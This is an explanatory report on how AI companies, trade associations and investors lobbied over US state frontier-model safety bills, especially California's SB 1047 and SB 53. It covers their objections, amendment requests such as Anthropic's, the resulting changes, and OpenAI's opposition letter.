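# How AI companies oppose safety legislation, and when they accept its core requirements

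## How companies take positions on bills, and what counts as accepting one

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and a few other US states have tried to place safety duties on the companies that build frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Bills usually identify these models by the computing power or money used to train them. They commonly require developers to write a plan for managing catastrophic risks, test for those risks, report serious incidents and let an outside body check the work. Developers, their trade associations and their investors have fought most of these bills, though not always on the same grounds. A company may sign a letter headed "oppose" because it wants no state law at all, or because it wants a specific change, such as moving a reporting deadline from three days to fifteen.

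### How a state bill moves

Several of the main cases come from California, so this section uses its procedure as the model. A member of either house introduces a bill, and the leadership sends it to one or more policy committees, depending on its subject. Each committee hears the author, supporters and opponents, then passes, amends or stops the bill. An appropriations committee then reviews the cost. A bill above a fairly low threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly) generally goes to the "suspense file", which the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* describes as a holding pen. Twice a year, the committee goes through hundreds of these bills and announces which will advance, often with amendments. The chairs typically give no public reason for these decisions.

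A surviving bill needs 21 of 40 votes in the Senate or 41 of 80 in the Assembly, and then repeats the whole process in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. The governor can sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but almost never does.

A company can try to influence a bill at every stage. It can testify at the committee hearing or write to the committee, whose staff prepare an analysis of the bill beforehand. The analysis typically lists the organizations for and against, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. The company can also meet the bill's author privately and offer replacement wording. It will usually get the meeting, because officials fear a refusal would look like a snub, one expert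 told researchers. After the final vote, it can lobby the governor for a veto, which means persuading one person instead of the dozens it may have to persuade in the legislature. The governor considers about 1,000 bills in 30 days, according to CSQ's *How the Three-Part California Legislative Session Works* (2022).

Campaign money takes longer to affect legislation. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. More recently, the firm and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) puts the super PAC's pledges at tens of millions of dollars.

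Many of the positions companies take on bills leave no public record. Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require lobbyists to report which side of a bill they are on (Reinvent Albany, *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills*, 2026). As of April 2026, New York did not, though a bill to require it was pending. Evidence of what companies wanted from New York bills therefore comes largely from published letters, press statements and news reporting.

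### Formal positions, and who takes them

Interest groups in California use a graded set of terms to state their positions on bills. The terms have no single official definition, but *Legislative Policy Committee Positions* (2010), published by the Association of California School Administrators (ACSA), gives their usual meanings. "Support if amended" means that the group will back the bill only if the author makes the changes it asks for. The much harsher "oppose unless amended" means that the group opposes the bill as it stands and works to defeat it. ACSA also had a "watch" position for bills on which it took no side but which might change.

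The lists in committee analyses record these positions at one moment and become outdated. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of California's second major frontier-model bill, warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions because the latest amendments were printed only the week before.

Developers such as Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic write letters about bills in their own names, as do investors. In 2024 the startup incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter that more than 130 founders signed. Trade associations write a large share of the other letters. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) represents employers of every kind, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents technology companies, and TechNet describes itself as a network of chief and senior executives.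 Chamber of Progress calls itself center-left. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) reported that a former head of Google's policy team launched it that year with money from Amazon, Google, Facebook and others.

Companies join such groups partly for help in fighting bills they dislike, according to Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024). But an association writes one letter for members with very different businesses. The five that joined TechNet on the day of that report included the AI developer Cohere, the chipmaker TSMC and the College Board, a college preparation organization. Members' power over the letter also varies between associations. Senior executives of Google and Amazon sit on TechNet's executive council, but Chamber of Progress (2026) told a human rights organization seeking its response to a critical report that its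 corporate partners have neither a vote nor a veto over its positions.

A company and its trade association can take opposite sides on a bill. OpenAI and Anthropic had both joined TechNet by October 2024, judging by the order of TechNet's *Member Announcements*. In September 2025, Anthropic supported SB 53, while TechNet, CalChamber and CCIA opposed it unless amended. An association's letter is therefore weak evidence of what any one member wants. It may reflect a compromise among members, the view of the largest members, or an objection that a company would rather not make under its own name.

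### What research has found about industry influence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Lobbying alone does not qualify, and neither does a bad law that industry did not influence. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with current and former congressional staff, academics and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups. They approached no one who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

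The experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence through academia in 10. Most worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older theory of capture, in which big firms seek strict rules to keep out small ones. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. These were the experts' opinions at a time when the first of the big state bills had barely appeared.

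Birhane and colleagues tried to count instances of capture in news coverage. They sorted capture into 27 mechanisms, from political donations to "playing victim", and two members of the team labelled each of 100 articles. They found 249 instances, and the most common justification, in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. The labels required judgment. Before discussing their choices, the two readers had picked identical mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the 25 from the researchers' own collection and 3% of the 75 from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs.

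*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in public comments of equal length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the citations from 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. The result is evidence against the popular theory that companies overwhelm officials with technical information that nobody else can match. Public comments alone do not look like a route to regulatory capture, but private meetings might still be one, and state legislators work differently from federal agencies.

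Industry can also shape the research that legislators later read. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a 2024 article that called for science- and evidence-based AI policy, reporting that five of the article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had for-profit industry affiliations that the article did not disclose.

None of this research traces a particular objection from a company's letter into the text of a bill. That would require sorting the objections first.

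### Three kinds of objection

Suppose a bill contains this invented clause:

> A developer shall send the results of its catastrophic-risk tests to the Attorney General at least 30 days before releasing a frontier model.

One company replies that developers keep adjusting a model until the last week before release, so results from a month earlier would describe a different product. It asks to deliver the results on the day of release instead. This is a *provision objection*, an objection to a fault in a specific clause that an amendment could fix. The bill's author can change the deadline and ask whether the company is now satisfied.

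A second company makes a *whole-bill objection*. It argues that the state should punish people who misuse AI and not regulate how models are built. Changing the deadline won't resolve this objection, because the company opposes the law itself.

A third agrees that developers should report their test results, but to a federal agency and under an act of Congress. It warns of a patchwork, the industry's usual word for differing state laws that a company must obey at the same time. This is a *forum objection*. It belongs with the whole-bill objections because rewording a state bill can't make it federal law, but a company that raises it accepts regulation in principle and disputes only who should impose it.

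An amendment can sometimes partly meet a forum objection. SB 53 allowed a state office to designate federal rules at least as strict as the state's, so that a company following the federal rule would count as obeying the state one. This arrangement, which lawyers call deemed compliance, reduces duplicated paperwork once a federal standard exists. A company that still objects has another concern, perhaps about having any binding standard before Congress acts.

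An objection to a single provision is harder to classify when it would have the same effect as opposing the whole bill. For example, a company could ask to make reporting optional in the invented clause. If reporting was the purpose of the bill, that amendment would defeat it. How to classify an objection therefore depends on both its form and whether the bill would keep its *core content*, the duties without which it would lose its purpose. Anthropic used the phrase "safety core" in a similar way during the fight over SB 1047, California's first major frontier-model bill.

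Predictions of harm can accompany any of the three. Google wrote that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and the Y Combinator letter said vague language could "kill California tech", according to an August 2024 CalMatters article carried by Local News Matters. A prediction can support a narrow request (this deadline will delay releases, so shorten it) or a broad one (companies will leave, so drop the bill).

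A prediction about a bill's effects is also hard to check when the bill fails. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told startup founders that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had said "everyone was going to leave", and that it had not happened. That is a fair reply to a forecast of mass departure, but a privacy law is weak evidence of how safety duties would affect AI developers.

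### What counts as a concession

A *concession*, as the word is used here, is acceptance of a bill's core content. The evidence for one comes in three grades.

In the strongest grade, *stated support*, a company says in writing that it accepts named duties in a named bill. Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, listed the safety plans, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections and penalties, and urged the legislature to pass them. A general statement that AI needs regulation does not qualify, because it commits the company to no particular duty. Even explicit support has limits as evidence. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that favor regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

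*Existing practice* is weaker evidence of acceptance. If a company already publishes a safety plan, it cannot easily argue that publishing one is impossible or ruinous. Anthropic applied this reasoning to its competitors when it wrote that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and "many other frontier AI companies already follow", naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. This did not mean those companies had agreed to the bill. A company can change its own policy at any time and pays no fine for falling short of it, and it may want to keep that freedom. Alternatively, it may want its practices made law for commercial reasons. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may seek this to avoid new compliance costs while forcing competitors to meet the same standard.

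*Inference from silence*, the weakest grade, means assuming that a company accepts any duty it did not criticize. Wiener reasoned this way from OpenAI's letter against SB 1047. But silence has many other explanations. A company that rejects the whole bill has no need to go through it clause by clause. It may also raise some points only in meetings, leave others to its trade association, or keep quiet about a provision that would be embarrassing to attack.

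The near-silence of large AI companies on whistleblower protection in 2024 was a poor guide to what the industry's associations would accept a year later. Local News Matters reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent California legislators long letters about SB 1047 that barely mentioned its protections for employees who report dangers. Google declined to comment when asked about those protections. In 2025, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet objected to the whistleblower section of SB 53, complaining that it rewrote settled law for a single industry. Their letter does not reveal what Google thought in 2024, because it came from different organizations and addressed a different bill.

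### The promises of 2023 and 2024

By the time the California Senate passed SB 1047 in May 2024, the largest developers had already publicly promised much of what such bills would require. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, secure unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and publish reports on what their systems could and could not do. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined that September. Chamber of Progress, which later opposed SB 53, responded to the industry's promise of testing with a press release titled *Tech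 agrees to internal and external testing prior to releasing AI systems*.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to the later bills. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a written plan for finding and managing severe risks, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The 16 companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

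Sponsors of state bills later said they were only making these promises binding. The promises are good evidence that companies accepted the conduct, but weak evidence that they accepted a law requiring it. A company that signed in Seoul had accepted in writing that developers should have safety frameworks. It had not accepted that a state attorney general should judge whether it followed its own framework, or that a court should fine it if it did not. Each company chose its own thresholds and could drop the promise without legal penalty. Wiener based his case for a legal requirement on that last point, telling legislators that nobody knew who would be running these companies in five years or what pressure they would be under to make a profit.

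## California SB 1047: objections to particular provisions and the amendments they produced

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, five months after he published an outline to collect early comments. The legislature then revised the bill repeatedly, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between early June and late August alone. Several objections are accurate for one version but wrong for the next, so it matters which version each critic was reading. The two large revisions came in June, when the Assembly's privacy committee rewrote the main definitions, and in mid-August, when Wiener accepted many changes that companies had requested.

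### What the bill required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed applied to "covered models", those that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models then had used about a tenth of that computing power.

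Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records of the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. After release, the developer had to file a signed statement of compliance every year and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year.

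Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A final clause added "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

Cloud providers had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Employees could report dangers to the state without retaliation, even if their employer had broken no law. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat was up to 10% of the model's computing cost, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

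Until August, the bill also provided for a Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would receive developers' certifications, write safety guidance and accredit auditors.

### An objection that made the bill stricter

In the spring version of the bill, a developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber called this a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer had to know whether a model qualified before training it, but could only find out by training it. CalChamber concluded that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models. That went too far, because the exemption was optional and a developer could accept the duties instead.

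The Assembly committee agreed with CalChamber that the timing made little sense, but chose its own remedy. It abolished the exemption, so every covered model carried the full set of duties.

### Vague words

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 2 that the bill was "rife with ambiguities". Its strongest example was "reasonable assurance". A developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the text's only explanation was that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". An earlier draft had been stricter, requiring a developer seeking the exemption to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, as a marked-up copy from the California Legislature shows.

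Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, made a related complaint in June, writing that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. This fits the spring text, which told developers to implement guidance from a state office that nobody had yet set up. The June amendments only required them to consider such guidance. When members of Congress later made a similar complaint, the bill's supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it did not oblige anyone to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and that NIST had in any case published some in July. But Meta's objection was still partly sound after the June amendments, because the protocol had to name specific tests "sufficient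 to provide reasonable assurance" before training began, and the field had not agreed on any.

In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. The amended bill listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. CalChamber still objected. In its *Floor Alert*, a leaflet urging legislators to vote no, it asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer "cannot totally eliminate the possibility" of harm by a third party. The bill prohibited release only when the risk was unreasonable, so some risks had to be acceptable. Where a court would draw the line was uncertain, as it is with any new product.

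Other complaints about vagueness overlooked relevant text in the bill. Andreessen Horowitz said that the definition of artificial intelligence could cover ordinary tools, and Y Combinator thought that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm. The definition was broad, but it imposed no duties by itself. As Wiener pointed out, a system also had to pass the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. NetChoice (2024), another technology trade association, argued that the "average market price" of computing power, which determined whether a model passed the $100 million threshold, would be "difficult to impossible" to determine, but the same clause let the developer make a reasonable estimate.

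CalChamber also complained in its leaflet that the bill "still defines 'critical harms' so broadly" that automated phishing campaigns would count. A phishing campaign could qualify only if it caused mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million. The vague part of the definition was the clause about other grave harms of comparable severity, which Anthropic asked Wiener to remove but CalChamber's leaflet did not mention.

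### Perjury

Until August, the bill required a senior officer to certify the developer's compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator's letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*).

Wiener (2024) called the perjury objection "categorically false" in a public reply on July 1. He correctly noted that perjury requires a knowing lie, so a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify.

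A month later, Andreessen Horowitz made a better version of the argument. It said an officer would have to swear to judgment calls about the size of the harms a model might cause and the chance that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them. Lawyers would advise the officer to list every conceivable risk, so the state would learn very little from the certificates. The warning about prison is still weak, since by the firm's own account California law requires knowledge of the relevant facts, and an officer who honestly underestimates a risk is not lying. The prediction about padded disclosures is more plausible, but it would apply to almost any required statement of risk, sworn or not.

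Wiener removed the perjury clause in August but gave up little by doing so. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, noted in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies would cover the new statements of compliance. The prison argument persisted nonetheless. In a letter that appears to date from August, the NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's association, listed "potential imprisonment" among the penalties. The letter also quotes the "hazardous capability" test, which the Assembly committee had deleted in June.

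### Startups and developers outside California

Wiener said repeatedly that startups were exempt because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that a company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, and the price would fall as chips improved. In August, Wiener added a minimum fine-tuning cost of $10 million, which no agency could change.

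The firm's other evidence was poor. It said that three existing models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. But it counted all the computing power used to train them, while the clause counted only the computing power used to fine-tune a covered model, and no covered model had yet been released. The firm also argued that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the definition of a developer included only those who did the original training or fine-tuned above the threshold.

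Andreessen Horowitz made a stronger objection when it wrote that nothing in the text linked the duties to California. Wiener had told Y Combinator that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, so moving to Texas would not exempt a company. Even the final bill did not say this, though one added sentence would have settled the matter. The firm concluded both that the bill placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce and that developers could avoid it by leaving California, two claims that are hard to reconcile.

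Google's forecast that California would become one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI is not tied to a particular provision, so it cannot be tested in this way.

### Models that other people alter

In the letter that Silicon Republic quoted, Y Combinator argued that the people who misuse a model, rather than its developer, should be held responsible. Government Technology reported that Meta objected to "disproportionate obligations on model developers". Meta had a direct interest because it publishes the weights of its Llama models, which anyone can download and change. According to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), Sherman argued that developers would be liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent. He wrote that they would stop releasing open models and that the market could narrow to a handful.

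The Assembly committee's analysis gave this objection some support. Under the June text, the original developer was responsible for a modified copy until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning. OpenAI had said that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. An outside party might therefore be able to change a model's behavior with very little fine-tuning.

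Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. SB 1047 was much narrower, he said, because only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The June text was broader than he described, because it also allowed court orders over an imminent threat and did not limit fines to cases of harm. The bill did not include that limit until August.

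Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts protect software developers from many negligence claims. However, the rule it cited concerns purely financial losses, so it would do little to protect a developer whose model had contributed to mass deaths. The firm was right that the protocols, annual reviews and audits were new obligations.

The August text made a developer responsible only for harms that its model caused or "materially enabled". Calvin's overview gave the example of a criminal who alters a model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch, in which case the original developer would not be liable. CalChamber's leaflet still said that developers would be "automatically liable" for whatever others built, and compared them to the maker of an engine that ends up in a dangerous car. The comparison leaves out both the "materially enabled" and "reasonable care" limits.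 A fairer criticism would have been that the original developer still had to take reasonable care over some copies that it could neither see nor recall.

The amendment also appears to have contained a drafting error. It defined an altered copy as one that had received less than 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excluded a copy fine-tuned for $1 million, although the committee was worried about cheap alterations. CalChamber did not include this problem in its list of unclear provisions.

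### Shutdown and open models

The requirement that developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which opponents called a kill switch, alarmed open-source developers. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* explained that once someone has downloaded an open model, its developer can no longer control it or switch it off.

Wiener said he had never intended the shutdown requirement to reach models outside a developer's control, and that recent amendments had made this "crystal clear", but the amended text was not quite that clear. The June definition covered the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the words about control applied only to the derivatives. Wiener's reading was still defensible, because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the limit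 arguably applied to those copies too. But a developer facing large fines should not have to rely on that reading. The final text fixed the problem by changing "a covered model" to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that every model would need a kill switch, since a developer could not know before training whether the bill would cover its model, but a company about to spend $100 million on computing power would surely know this. The firm's warning that hackers could exploit shutdown code had more merit, but the bill did not require such code inside the model. The Assembly committee had worded its amendment to let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware.

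Liability posed a greater risk to open models than the shutdown clause did. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported critics' concern that heightened liability might discourage companies such as Meta from releasing these models, which would hurt startups that cannot afford to train their own. The August amendments reduced that risk but did not remove it. The shutdown rule did not require Meta to act on downloaded copies, but before publishing a model's weights, Meta would still have to judge how others might use them.

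### Customer checks by cloud providers

CalChamber said in its leaflet that the customer checks would violate privacy and drive customers away from American cloud providers. The bill required providers to record a customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, contact information and internet addresses, and to keep records of the process for seven years. The checks applied only to the handful of very large customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. Providers could ask a corporate customer for company contacts instead of an individual's details. A first violation carried a fine of up to $50,000.

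CalChamber also objected in its leaflet that a provider would have to predict whether a customer "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model". That wording was out of date, because the June amendments had changed "deploy" to "train", and the final bill kept "train". Anthropic made a better argument against the same section, that it duplicated existing federal requirements and had little to do with the safety of developers.

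### Anthropic's "support if amended" letter

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which was to consider SB 1047 next. The company did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic requested. It said it might or might not support the bill if the legislature made only some of them.

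Anthropic first set out what it wanted to keep, a "safety core" of three ideas: developers of frontier models should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about how it works, and have an incentive to make it effective. The company had applied its own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two product launches and found it a reasonable burden for anyone able to train a covered model. This counts as stated support, backed by existing practice, for part of the bill's core content as defined above.

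Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or court orders before any damage has occurred. The July text let the state sue over an inadequate protocol even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which practices prevented catastrophes, though such enforcement might suit a mature industry. Its own executives had spent months on the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first attempt to use it uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic said a state office with no experience of building frontier models could easily lock in the wrong practices and might also have a political agenda.

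Anthropic proposed to let each company write its own protocol. The state could act early if a developer failed to produce, publish or follow one, if it made false statements about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise the law would rely on deterrence, by making a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its protocol fell short of best practices and this materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if somebody else had misused the model.

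Anthropic disagreed with much of the industry on this last point, and its argument directly answers CalChamber's engine analogy. It wrote that a court would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. But developers can train an AI system to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that they have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

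Deterrence has the advantage of using knowledge that developers have and legislators lack. Anthropic said the approach should appeal to people who doubt the risks, since they could choose not to guard against them "at their own peril", but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. A company can lose no more than it owns, which may be far less than the damage, and the penalty for a catastrophe will not deter a company that thinks one is impossible. The Assembly committee had quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

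Anthropic wanted the bill's whistleblower section to protect reports about false statements and breaches of a company's protocol, which would have left out employees who thought the protocol itself was too weak. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that legislators had expanded the section after current and former AI company employees published an open letter. The employees had complained that existing protections focused on illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them were still legal.

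### What Anthropic got

Wiener's August amendments dealt with most of the list. The table compares the company's main requests with the text that passed.

| Anthropic's request | August text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow action before harm only over a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophe | Most fines require harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General can seek a court order over any violation | Partly adopted |
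| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging "reasonable care" | Lists it as one of four factors | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolishes it, but moves its main powers to the Government Operations Agency | Partly adopted |
| Drop the uniform pricing rules for computing power and AI models | Drops them | Adopted |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Keeps them | Refused |
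| Limit whistleblower protection to reports of false statements and breaches of the protocol | Also protects reports of any unreasonable risk of critical harm | Refused |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower section | Keeps them, but lets them use the developer's reporting process | Partly adopted |
| Expect less precision about tests before training | Requires specific test records before release instead, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | Partly adopted |
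| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Removes them | Adopted |
| Exclude military operations from "critical harms" and delete the catch-all clause | Does neither | Refused |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Requires publication, and gives the Attorney General the full version on request | Adopted |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Sets it at $10 million, alongside 3 × 10^25 operations | Partly adopted |
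| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage | No longer mentions deletion, and adds nothing about storage | Partly adopted |
| Extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days | Keeps 72 hours | Refused |

Four of Anthropic's requests succeeded, six partly succeeded and four failed. Anthropic was not solely responsible for the changes, since others had also objected to the perjury clause and the pricing rules. Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

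The amended bill was weaker than Anthropic had proposed in one respect. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state enforce the duty to publish a protocol even if no harm had occurred. Under the August text, a developer that published nothing faced a court order, but no fine unless harm or an imminent threat resulted. The amendments made the audit requirement stricter. The June text would have made audits compulsory in 2028, but the final bill started them in 2026 and required a state agency to write binding rules for the auditors.

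On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent Governor Newsom the company's assessment of the amended bill, but did not ask him to sign it. Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill was "halfway between" the original and Anthropic's version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though "we are not certain of this".

Amodei's largest remaining doubt concerned the audits. Auditors would check compliance with every requirement, including the duty of reasonable care, under rules from the Government Operations Agency, so the audits might bring back the prescriptive standards that Anthropic had opposed. The Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred also remained open to overreach. The bill also kept the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower section. Amodei thought the burdens would probably be manageable if officials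 used their powers with restraint.

He agreed that a federal law might in theory be the best way to deal with such risks, but he did not expect Congress to act in time, since he thought serious misuse could be one to three years away. OpenAI opposed the amended bill.

### CalChamber's answer to the amendments

CalChamber acknowledged in its leaflet that the amendments had "touched on certain concerns", including perjury and the timing of tests, but said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill and called for a national approach. Most of the rest of the leaflet listed clauses that CalChamber considered unclear or excessive.

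CalChamber (2024) had already taken this position in March, when it told the Senate that the federal government was addressing the issue. In May, a coalition letter published by the software industry association SIIA (2024) urged legislators to let NIST finish its work first. Over the next five months, CalChamber raised and dropped objections to particular clauses, but it continued to object that the state was the wrong forum.

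A sponsor who receives such a leaflet can conclude that amendments will not make the group neutral, because the group has said so. The sponsor then has no reason to weaken a useful clause to win it over. But the individual complaints may still be correct, and other people will read them, including undecided legislators and the governor. The shutdown definition needed fixing regardless of who objected to it. Removing the perjury provision ended a frightening claim and barely weakened the bill. The complaint about phishing needed a short reply but no amendment.

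It also helps to ask each opponent, in writing, which changes would alter its position. Anthropic had volunteered this information, which was unusual. The Assembly committee's June list showed 19 organizations as simply opposed, including the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, and only two, BSA The Software Alliance and California Life Sciences, as opposed unless amended. Wiener had invited Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz to send detailed proposals, and on July 1 he said that neither had. Andreessen Horowitz's 14-page reply cited section numbers throughout but did not suggest replacement wording for any of them.

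On September 6, CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, complaining of "unrealistic guarantees" and liability "regardless of culpability". By then the bill required no guarantees, and its standard of reasonable care was a test of culpability. Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

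## OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 and Senator Wiener's reply

OpenAI came out against SB 1047 on August 21, 2024, the same day Amodei told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Wiener and sent copies to the leader of the Senate, the members of the Assembly and Newsom. Unlike Anthropic, which had listed the clauses it wanted to change, OpenAI (2024) requested no amendments. It argued that California should leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government. Wiener replied within hours that OpenAI appeared to have accepted the bill's main duties, since it had not criticized them.

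### What Kwon argued

Kwon began by thanking Wiener's staff for several months of discussions. He said OpenAI supported "the intent behind some" of the bill's provisions, above all the aim that developers build and release frontier models safely. He then offered to outline "some of our key concerns".

Kwon's main argument was about national security. SB 1047 required safety protocols for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and gave enforcement and compliance duties to the Attorney General and a new Board of Frontier Models. Kwon wrote that such risks belonged with federal bodies, among them the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new office within NIST, because they had the technical knowledge and could handle the international side. He warned that if states competed with them for the few qualified people, expertise would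 be spread too thinly.

SB 1047 left testing to developers, so the letter's most concrete point, that experts are scarce, is a weaker objection to the bill than it would be to a state laboratory that tested models itself. Wiener (2024) had also explained, in a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren ten days earlier, that the bill referred to NIST's standards and industry best practices so that its requirements could change as they did. California would still have needed some specialists to write the rules for auditors and judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

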